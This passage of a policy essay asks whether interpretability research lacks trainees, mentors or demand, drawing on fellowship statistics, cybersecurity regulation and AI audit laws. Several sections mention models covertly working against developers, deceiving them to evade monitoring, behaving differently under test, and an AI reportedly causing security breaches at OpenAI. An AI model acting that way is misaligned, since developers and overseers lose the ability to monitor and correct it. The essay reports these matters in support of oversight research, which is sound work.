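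Even the voluntary arrangements require a large share of the available evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give employee-like access to six METR staff, about a sixth of METR's workforce in August. Amodei wants every leading AI company to accept evaluators on such terms. Five companies with six evaluators each would need 30 people, nearly all of METR. This is good evidence of a shortage of people who can evaluate AI systems. It supports training more interpretability researchers only to the extent that evaluators come to rely on interpretability or the same people could do either job.

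### Would more people help?

We can't tell from headcount alone whether a field is small because people have overlooked it, in which case newcomers should find plenty to do, or because its problems are so hard that few people make progress on them.

Ho and Amodei both think there is plenty to do. Ho lists several puzzles, including how models represent information and how to find circuits on a large scale, and Amodei writes that recent results have opened many directions "in parallel". A hundred people could work on separate problems at once. But if progress depends on a better idea of what the parts of a model are, many of them could end up refining the same mistaken approach. Sparse autoencoders, for example, disappointed many researchers within a year or two of raising their hopes. More people would have produced more results with them and perhaps been disappointed sooner, which would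 have had some value.

A beginner also needs someone to suggest a problem and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and experienced mentors are scarce. Growth of 21 percent a year means roughly one newcomer for every five people already in the field. To go from 122 FTEs to 1,000 in five years, the field would have to grow 52 percent a year, or roughly one newcomer for every two people already in it. Even if nobody left, more than half of its researchers would then have less than two years' experience.

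## The case that mentors and jobs are scarcer than beginners

Some field-builders think that plenty of people want to work in interpretability and the rest of AI safety, but that too few experienced researchers have time to supervise them and too few organisations can hire them. If so, another introductory course would mostly add to the number of people waiting for a mentor or a job.

### Seventeen applicants for every offer

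Many newcomers try to enter through a fellowship, and the best records come from MATS, which places people with mentors for ten to twelve weeks. For its summer 2026 round, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications and 126 offers. That is an acceptance rate of 5.7 percent, or about 17 applicants for every offer. Three rounds earlier only 878 people had completed an application, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

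MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, according to a senior member of MATS in the discussion under the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. For summer 2025, the same person puts the rate at 4.3 percent of those who entered the first stage, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. Small differences between published rates may therefore reflect only who counts as an applicant.

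Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. SPAR, which is remote and pays no stipend, lets people apply to several projects at once. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13 percent of those who applied to one or two projects and 33 percent of those who applied to six or more, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Individual projects drew between five and 249 applications. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag believes that ERA, a paid fellowship, makes offers to about 1 percent of applicants.

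These rates overstate the number of people left with nothing, because the same people apply to several programmes. The blogger spent about 60 hours applying to seven and received three offers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26 percent of applicants in the summer 2026 round had applied to MATS before. If admission decisions were independent, someone who applied to five programmes that each took 5 percent would have a 23 percent chance of getting into at least one. But the decisions aren't independent, because programmes look for similar things, so a few people get several offers and many get none.

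A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the rejected applicants were good enough. In summer 2026, 804 of the MATS applicants reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so mentors wanted at least 50% more people than they could take. They may have wanted more, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank twenty people, but they left 615 of the 804 unranked.

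Some of the 615 might have done well. MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier rounds with the ratings that mentors later gave the people admitted. Information in the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how well they did in the program. The comparison leaves out everyone MATS rejected, which probably makes applications look less informative than they are. Even so, selection this noisy will turn away some people who would have succeeded.

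*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) draws on rejection letters from 20 organisations. The writer, who has received several such letters, calls some rejected applicants "near misses", people who would have suited the programme if it had had room, but can't say how many there are. Almost half the letters recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, so applicants who had already taken those courses were directed back to introductory material.

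### What employers said they lacked

In 2024, MATS staff investigated the common claim that AI safety's greatest shortage was of research leaders. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) held 31 anonymous interviews, of 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The study summarises the consensus but doesn't count how many people held each view.

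It sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. The study's examples of iterators include two interpretability researchers, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers of people and projects. Demand for each type depended on the employer:

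| Employer or funder | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and didn't want a second connector. These organisations began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on existing lines of research.

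In a comment on the study, a co-author recalled many interviewees saying they wanted something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The co-author estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team thought the study still gave too little weight to managers, the role the team considered most important to fill at the time.

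The study only partly supports the claim about mentors and jobs. Employers were short of managers, but they were short of iterators too, and an iterator hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more of extra training. That is a reason to train people further, to the standard employers want. The original claim about research leaders held mainly for mid-sized organisations, and even those often cared more about a manager's people skills than about vision.

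One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Existing organisations' hiring plans don't include people who would start new ones.

### Supervisors become the main complaint

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews. This time the main complaint was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers with money to hire chose people who needed almost no supervision, even though many talented juniors were applying.

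Because a bad hire uses up supervision that the organisation can't replace, employers relied mostly on having worked with a candidate themselves or on the word of a colleague they trusted. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Beginners struggle to get such a reference without first working under somebody, which helps explain why they compete so hard for fellowships.

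The interviews also showed that some large organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Employers still wanted iterators in 2025, though most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments.

MATS has an interest in these findings because they make fellowships like its own look essential. Like the 2024 study, the update synthesizes impressions, so it can't show how many jobs a given number of extra supervisors would create.

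### How supervision limits growth

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how a shortage of mentors slows a field's growth. Suppose there are 20 mentors and each takes on 2 new trainees a year. A quarter of the trainees become mentors 4 years after they start, and no mentor leaves.

In year 1 the mentors take on 40 trainees, 10 of whom will become mentors in year 5. The field has 20 mentors until then, 30 in year 5, 40 in year 6 and 60 in year 8. In year 9 the first trainees of this larger group of mentors become mentors themselves, and the total reaches 75. By year 11 it is 120, and growth is settling at about 25 percent a year.

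The long-run rate follows from a short equation. Let *k* be the number of trainees each mentor takes on per year, *p* the share who become mentors, *d* the number of years this takes, and *g* the factor by which the number of mentors grows each year. Then

g^(d − 1) × (g − 1) = k × p

The right-hand side is the number of future mentors that one mentor produces in a year. Those trainees start mentoring *d* years later. The year before they start, there are g^(d − 1) mentors for each original one, and the newcomers must increase that number by a fraction g − 1. With *k* = 2, *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 4, *g* is about 1.25.

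The table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Long-run growth per year | Mentors in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 120 |
| Start with 40 mentors | 25% | 240 |
| 4 trainees per mentor each year | 38% | 280 |
| 2 years to become a mentor | 37% | 357 |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 19% | 68 |

Starting with twice as many mentors doubles the field's size at every date but doesn't change its growth rate. The field grows faster if each mentor takes on more trainees or if trainees become mentors sooner. But if each mentor takes on four trainees instead of two, and the reduced attention halves the share who become mentors, growth stays at 25 percent.

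In practice, programmes vary a lot in how much experience mentors need. At LASR Labs, a London programme, an experienced researcher supervises a team of three or four. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* invites people to mentor once they have about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS graduate. By that standard, a trainee could mentor within a year or so. Learning to direct a team's research presumably takes longer.

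The most detailed account of interpretability supervision is in Nanda's call for applicants to the MATS round that began in September 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Nanda thinks a mentor mainly provides "research taste", which includes choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that could settle it, and knowing when to give up. People learn these skills slowly because it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was right, but an experienced researcher can apply them in minutes.

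Supervision therefore takes little of a mentor's time. Nanda meets each pair of trainees for an hour and a half a week, so eight trainees take six hours, plus some messages. But Nanda chooses those eight carefully. Applicants first spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem, about 32 of them go through a five-week trial, and the best eight or so continue. Nanda expects them to work independently, and less capable trainees would need more supervision.

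### Some willing mentors find no place either

Figures from MATS also complicate the idea that mentors are the limit. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 trainees in total, while MATS expected to take 80. For the winter 2026 round, MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants.

Not all of the applicants would have been good mentors. Advisers scored them, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some who scored between 5 and 7. But MATS chose those cut-offs partly to fit the number of trainees it planned to take, so it probably turned some mentors away because the programme was too small. More funding might have let it accept them.

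Part of the shortage of interpretability places at MATS also seems to come from a judgement about priorities. After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research. A year later it accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor than of those in evaluations or oversight.

### Textbooks, models and salaries

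Courses could make up for a shortage of mentors if the field agreed on what to teach, but interpretability researchers are still arguing about their basic concepts. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* says "the first textbook is years away". It asks for a strong research record in any field and some earlier work on interpretability. Everyone on the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, and newcomers have to learn much of this from people who already do it.

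They also need a model to study. Companies let the public send text to their best models but generally don't release the parameters, which outsiders need to record the activations or turn features up and down. Even people on Anthropic's four-month fellowship mainly use open models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Only the company's staff can routinely do interpretability on its newest models.

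Computing power is easier to provide than mentors or jobs. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for it over four months, and a SPAR project can apply for up to $30,000 for all its research expenses. Much useful work costs less than that, but most small groups can't train a substitute network with tens of millions of features, like the one Anthropic used in its Dallas and Austin study.

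Jobs are concentrated too. In McAleese's 2025 table, Anthropic and Goodfire account for 69 of the 122 full-time equivalents, though the Anthropic figure includes other safety staff. Decisions at a couple of companies can therefore determine how many interpretability jobs exist in a given year. Companies also recruit the people they train. More than 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time.

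High pay also draws researchers from universities to AI companies. The Anthropic advertisement offers a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares, which few universities could match. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for AI companies. The technology is part of the attraction, since researchers at OpenAI work with models months ahead of public ones. Chandar and Frazier worry about society's ability to govern AI, but the departures also affect training, because professors who leave no longer teach courses or supervise doctorates.

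When a professor leaves for a company, how much training the field loses depends on the company. Nanda works at Google DeepMind and still supervises dozens of outsiders. LASR Labs also draws supervisors from Google DeepMind, as well as from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group Apollo and leading British universities. But this kind of mentoring requires the employer's permission, whereas teaching is part of a professor's job.

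### Managers, founders and university posts

If supervision is the bottleneck, one remedy is to take other work off the supervisors. MATS employs research managers, who help trainees plan and keep their projects moving. In the winter 2023–24 round, mentors reported that this support had saved them a median of four productive hours and helped them accomplish a median of 10 percent more. If it let mentors take on 10 percent more trainees, and the same share of trainees became mentors, growth in the example would rise from 25 to 27 percent a year. The gain is modest, but managers are easier to find than mentors because many of their skills carry over from other industries. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called the search for amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

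*AI safety undervalues founders* argues for creating more organisations. A founder can create jobs for many researchers, but the essay contends that AI safety gives higher status, and often better pay, to people who do research themselves. It reports that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 50 percent a year, while the number of working researchers is growing by only 25 percent. At 25 percent a year, a field grows sixfold in eight years. The essay calls for growth of 10 to 100 times, which would require 33 to 78 percent a year over the same period. Its author founded a field-building organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

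A critic in the comments replied that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb many people, so growth doesn't depend on founders. The critic favours new organisations only when their founders understand the problem well, and expects many young founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. The critic also worries that a bigger field attracts people who try to game its selection. The essay's response is that later stages can keep their standards high. According to the essay, a range of research directions, including interpretability, could also absorb more people.

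The two also disagreed about whether growth had already lowered quality at MATS. The essay's author said measures of trainees' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The critic thought the typical trainee had obviously got worse, and that half could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS (2026) later found that mentors' average ratings had stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. This supports neither view, though mentors who care mainly about research skill may not notice the weakness the critic described.

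MATS now says it trains founders as well as researchers. Investors could fund some new organisations if customers want what they sell, and Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* cites cybersecurity as the precedent. Donors could also endow university posts in interpretability. A professor can supervise doctoral students for years and teach many others, which would help with both the shortage of mentors and the lack of a curriculum. However, these posts would produce few new mentors within five years, and the professors could still leave for a company.

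The employers whom MATS interviewed in 2025 suggested two changes that would help them find good candidates they now overlook, without adding supervisors. They wanted each mentor to write a standard evaluation of the trainee's judgement, speed and independence, and some wanted four-week trials that would let them assess four or five times as many people.

### Learning without a mentor

One reply is that beginners can start without waiting for a place. Anyone can download an open model and study its activations, and Nanda offers a free collection of papers, tutorials and code that newcomers can load into a chatbot and ask about. Some people can also learn quickly, since five of Nanda's eight trainees in one round had done little or no interpretability before.

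However, those five had a mentor and had passed a demanding selection process. People working alone can learn the techniques, but they may take months to discover that they chose a poor problem. They will also lack a recommendation from an established researcher, which employers in the 2025 interviews trusted more than published work.

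## The case that interpretability lacks the demand that built cybersecurity

Another explanation for the gap is that few organisations have a reason to pay for interpretability. Companies employ security workers because attacks cost them money, and because laws, contracts and insurers require security work. Hardly any of these require an organisation to employ interpretability researchers. If weak demand is the main cause of the gap, more courses and mentors will mostly produce trained people who can't find interpretability jobs.

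### Breaches that companies had to announce

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, who learned of it only weeks later. The legislature responded with Senate Bill 1386, which from 1 July 2003 required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians if an unauthorised person obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

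The law made breaches more expensive, though it didn't require anyone to hire a security worker. A company that could once keep quiet about a breach now had to write to its customers, who could leave or sue. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. After protests from other states, it extended the notices to about 145,000 people across the country. A year later it agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission a $10 million penalty and $5 million for consumers, and to have an outside assessor check its security every two years for 20 years. By 2018 every US state had a notification law.

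Some rules did require organizations to assign people to security. US health privacy regulations issued in 2003 required hospitals and health insurers to designate a security official. New York's financial regulator went further in 2017, requiring most of the banks and insurers it supervises to designate a chief information security officer and use qualified cybersecurity staff.

Rules didn't create all of these jobs, though. ISC2's first workforce study, from 2004, estimated that 1.3 million security professionals were already working worldwide, before the two largest private and military schemes described below had taken effect. Attacks and the growth of online business had presumably created most of those jobs, and the rules then spread similar jobs to organisations that might have gone without.

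### Card payments and insurance

The card companies published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in December 2004. It is a contractual requirement, not a law. The card companies impose it on banks, and the banks impose it on the shops and websites whose payments they process, so it applies to almost every business that takes cards.

Several of its requirements create recurring work. Under the early versions, a merchant had to review its security logs every day, scan its network every quarter and commission a simulated attack every year. The largest merchants also needed a yearly on-site assessment. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown it complied. A retailer's security manager could now compare the cost of an analyst with a known monthly fine.

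Insurers began selling cover for computer attacks in the late 1990s. Notification laws helped this market grow by creating a new cost for companies to insure against and a record of breaches that insurers could use to estimate losses. After a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, American prices rose 130 percent in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers also began refusing customers who lacked basic protections, such as a second login step. The effect on hiring is hard to measure, because a company can meet many of these conditions by buying software or an outside service.

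### From a military rule to a certificate

The US Defense Department's rules are the clearest example of a requirement creating demand for trained people. Directive 8570.1, issued in August 2004, required everyone who did security work on the department's systems to be trained and certified. A manual issued in December 2005 sorted these jobs into technical and management categories, each with three levels, and listed the commercial certificates accepted at each level. The CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), which ISC2 awards, was one of those accepted for the top management level.

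Each branch of the department then had to find its security posts, record them in its personnel systems and budget for training and examinations. The main groups of staff had until the end of 2010 to comply. New employees generally had six months to pass, while contractors needed the certificate before they started. A standard clause added to defence contracts in January 2008 let the department bar uncertified contractor staff from security work on its systems. Companies bidding for these contracts therefore had to advertise for people with the right certificate, which gave people who wanted those jobs a reason to pay for a course.

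The rule applied mostly to existing posts, so it created more demand for certificates than for workers. The department replaced the original directive with Directive 8140.01 in 2015 and replaced the manual in February 2023. Staff can now meet the basic requirement with an approved degree or course instead of a certificate, though they must also show that they can do the job.

### What an examination needs

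The department could require the CISSP in 2005 because ISC2 had introduced it in 1994, after several years of work on a "common body of knowledge" for the profession. ISC2 still updates the exam by asking working professionals which tasks they perform and how important each one is. The exam outline in force since April 2024 has eight subjects, weighted from 10 percent for secure software development to 16 percent for security and risk management.

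This works because security professionals agree on many of the answers. If an exam asked what a company should do first when it dismisses a network administrator, nearly all of them would say to cut off the administrator's access. An examiner can mark responses against the agreed answer, even though it may not be the best one.

The CISSP also requires five years of paid work in at least two of the eight subjects, though a degree or another certificate can count for up to one of those years. Few interpretability researchers could meet a similar rule. McAleese's method gives a total of only about 40 full-time equivalents at the field's organisations in 2021.

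An interpretability examination could still test some things today. A candidate could train a probe on an open model, check whether it works on new kinds of text, and explain why the probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. A candidate could also suppress a group of features and choose a suitable comparison. Examiners could mark the code and the reasoning without settling what the right units of analysis are.

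They could also set a practical test like those security testers take. Candidates for the OSCP, a well-known certificate, get almost 24 hours to break into machines with planted weaknesses, and then write a report. An interpretability candidate could get a model with a planted fault, as teams at Anthropic did in the exercise Amodei described. The examiner would know the right answer, so success would be easy to judge.

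But an AI auditor would most need to know when a search has been thorough enough to report that a model has no serious fault. This skill would be hard to test, because no examiner has a large model known to be free of faults, and faults that arise in ordinary training may look quite different from planted ones. An exam would also go out of date quickly. One written in 2024 would probably have centred on sparse autoencoders, which many researchers found disappointing within a year or so. A certificate in running experiments carefully would stay relevant longer, though it would resemble a general research qualification.

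### Audit laws for AI companies

Lawmakers are starting to create demand for outside checks on AI companies. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The act requires a yearly independent audit, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York does.

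The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check that it is following the plan and meeting the law's other requirements. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. That creates some demand for safety researchers, but the audit provisions don't mention interpretability, and a specialist in testing model behaviour would qualify.

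The company's own plan could still require interpretability. If a developer promised to examine a model's internal workings before every release, the auditor would have to check that it did, and would need someone who could judge the work. But that check gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. Irwin calls the rule "a fairly light touch requirement" because it only holds companies to their own promises.

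The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a first violation and 0.6 percent for a later one.

A proposal in Massachusetts is stricter. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, says it aims for the country's most stringent state safeguards for AI. It would require yearly compliance audits and have independent evaluators assess the most capable models for catastrophic risk about every four months. Evaluators would get access to models in advance and could question the companies. They could do much of the assessment by giving a model dangerous or tempting tasks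 and watching what it does. Some might also want to look inside the model, especially if they suspected it behaved differently when it detected a test.

The proposal may not become law. The state Senate passed it on 24 July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by 3 December, and the bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

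The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also require independent audits. At the largest developers, auditors would check that the company follows its own methods for monitoring and reducing risk, and would also judge whether those methods are good enough. An auditor might well ask what the company's interpretability team had found, but this bill too requires an outside judgement about risk. Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill, under which the government would do some of the checking while independent organisations built up their staff.

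Even a strict law of this kind would apply to few companies. California's 2003 law covered any business with the relevant data about Californians, and the card standard covers even corner shops, but very few developers train models at the scale Illinois specifies. If ten of them qualified and each audit took ten people a full year, the law would support 100 jobs, many of them for lawyers, managers and testing specialists. If all 100 went to interpretability researchers, that would be a large number for the field, but it wouldn't create a profession of millions. A profession that size would also need jobs at the many organisations that only use AI models, but most of them use models from a few developers and can't see the parameters.

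### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The clearest demand for interpretability so far is voluntary. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will examine its models and safeguards. The terms, several of which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, give each a different assignment:

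| Assessor | Assignment | Requires study of model internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | No |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward; probably also a test of its monitoring | No |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | No |
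| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six. Apollo will ask, among other things, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Researchers can investigate much of this by reading the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

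McAleese's 2025 table listed Transluce as an interpretability organisation, but the work it will do for OpenAI is not interpretability. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's tests, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce takes no payment for this and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A newcomer who trained in interpretability and joined such an organisation might spend much of their time on behavioural testing.

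Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. If so, it is better evidence of demand for interpretability as engineering help than as independent oversight.

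Goodfire would struggle to combine the two roles. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Illinois bars an auditor from auditing a company if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire probably couldn't audit Anthropic under that law. Independent oversight that relied on interpretability would need specialists at organisations without such ties.

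The OpenAI agreements are also temporary, and the company is free not to renew them, so an organisation deciding whether to hire permanent staff can't count on the work continuing. A merchant's daily log review, by contrast, continues for as long as the merchant takes cards. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers also think the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised.

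### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire is the best test of whether customers will pay for interpretability when no rule requires it. In December 2024, the company launched Ember, a service that lets customers find features inside certain open models and turn them up or down. Contrary Research, which is owned by a venture investor, lists Apollo Research, the retailer Rakuten and the testing company Haize Labs as early partners. Goodfire also worked on scientific discovery with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that developed the genetic model Evo 2, and Radical AI, a materials company.

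These partners use interpretability itself, so their use is closer to real demand than the audit laws are. But they use it for varied purposes, including security, better control of a model and new findings in biology. A customer also may not hire its own researcher, since a service like Ember is partly meant to reduce the need for one.

Judging by its published prices, the service alone probably could not have supported many jobs in 2025. Goodfire charged up to $1.90 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used its full allowance every minute for a year would have paid about $50,000 at the top price. It would take more than six such customers to cover $315,000, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised salary range for an interpretability researcher, before paying for any computing. Large customers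 may have negotiated other terms, and Goodfire has probably earned more from direct collaborations.

Recent events suggest some buyers value the skills far more highly. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. OpenAI then explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined.

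This resembles the way attacks led companies to spend on security. An AI system caused damage that its developer couldn't explain, and the developer turned to people who might. Goodfire has also worked on the next step, finding what to change. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test corrections. If incidents become more frequent or more costly, developers may hire many more people who can do this, whether or not a law requires it. But OpenAI's interest is only one case, and few other buyers have as much money to spend.

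### Rules that arrive before methods

Requiring AI companies to use interpretability could increase demand for people trained in it, but researchers still disagree about whether and when its methods work. A company could meet such a rule by hiring someone to run an approved probe for deception before each release and record that the result stayed below a threshold. This would create a job, and perhaps a certificate for it, but the result might mean very little. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* makes the broader point that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

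Cybersecurity has plenty of examples of such box-ticking. An assessor certified the retailer Target under the card standard in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen 40 million of its customers' card numbers. The standard also required staff to change their passwords every 90 days. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that someone who knew a person's old password could often work out the new one within seconds, because people make small, predictable changes. NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017, after companies had spent more than a decade enforcing them.

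Supporters of early rules can reply that cybersecurity rules also came before good methods, and that the field gained from them. The rules gave organisations budgets and staff, and people found out what failed. Some of the benefits were measurable. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state notification laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

The reply is only partly convincing. When the card companies wrote their standard, firewalls, encryption and log reviews had been in use for years, even if nobody had good evidence of how much each one helped. When these methods failed, companies often found out because stolen card numbers turned up in fraudulent purchases. If a probe fails to flag a deceptive model, no comparable sign may appear for a long time. A rule requiring a specific interpretability method could keep people busy with a bad one for longer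 than the password rule did. Amodei gave a similar reason in 2025 for not yet requiring "brain scans" of models.

California's 2003 law avoided this problem by making companies disclose failures and letting them decide how to prevent the next one. Illinois has a similar rule alongside its audits. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Interpretability researchers might help a company detect or explain such an incident, but the company could use another method if it worked better.

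But the Illinois rule puts much less pressure on companies than California's did. ChoicePoint had to write to the people whose records it had sold, and the publicity got customers, journalists and regulators involved. Illinois exempts incident reports from its public records law. Officials may pass individual reports on to legislators, but they have to provide only a yearly anonymised summary, the first due by January 2029. A developer also has to report only what it has learned, so one that never looks inside its models may have less to report.

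## The case against putting interpretability ahead of other safety work

Interpretability could be the right size even though it is small. How far it should grow depends on what another researcher would achieve there compared with elsewhere in AI safety, not on how many people work in cybersecurity. Someone who can run careful experiments on models could also test them for dangerous abilities, design safeguards for untrusted models, or build deliberately flawed models to study how the flaws arise.

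Some critics doubt that interpretability would make AI much safer even if it succeeded. Others think its main methods have already failed.

### Would understanding a model make it safer?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) reviewed 20 ways Neel Nanda had suggested interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and disagreed with most of them. The recurring objection is that there are probably easier ways to get these benefits than looking inside the model.

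Nanda hoped that interpretability would help researchers predict what future models will be able to do. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers usually notice a new behaviour first and explain it later. For example, models learn quite suddenly during training to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers could see this by checking at intervals whether the model could copy a random sequence. When they looked inside the model, they learned that components called induction heads appeared at the same time, but this didn't help them predict the next such jump.

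Detecting deception was the main reason many people gave for doing interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël cites safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model. Charbel-Raphaël puts the field of 2023 at level two. Better tools might still not be enough, because there may be no deceptive plan to find. Hubinger gives the example of a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model could behave well whenever someone is watching without having worked out what it would do when no one is.

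Another proposal was to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël thought this was bound to fail, because features aren't dangerous individually. A model with a feature for guns may only be good at recognising guns. Anthropic's later experiment with Claude Mythos Preview supports this point, since the features for unsafe code helped restrain the model.

Charbel-Raphaël preferred to provoke bad behaviour with hostile prompts, build small deceptive models to study, and watch for the conditions that deception requires, such as long-term goals. He predicted in the essay that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting.

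Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason to keep some people working on interpretability without a detailed plan. But it applies equally to any other speculative research, so it doesn't help much in deciding how many people to train in interpretability.

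### How complete does an explanation have to be?

An explanation can be correct and still leave out the dangerous part of a model. A sceptic and a defender discussed how to measure what an explanation leaves out in a 2023 debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Researchers can replace one component of a model with a simple program that does only what their explanation describes, then see how much worse the model predicts text. The explanation scores 100 percent if the predictions get no worse, and zero if the program does no better than always outputting the component's average.

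The defender's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. A loose version of the explanation scored 77 percent, and a more specific one scored 30 to 40 percent. The sceptic thought an explanation of a whole large model would need to score about 99 percent. By the sceptic's rough calculation, GPT-4 would lose only about 2 percent of its performance on this kind of scale if it became as weak as its predecessor, GPT-3.5. So an explanation that scored 90 percent might describe only grammar and common knowledge, and miss everything that made GPT-4 worth worrying about.

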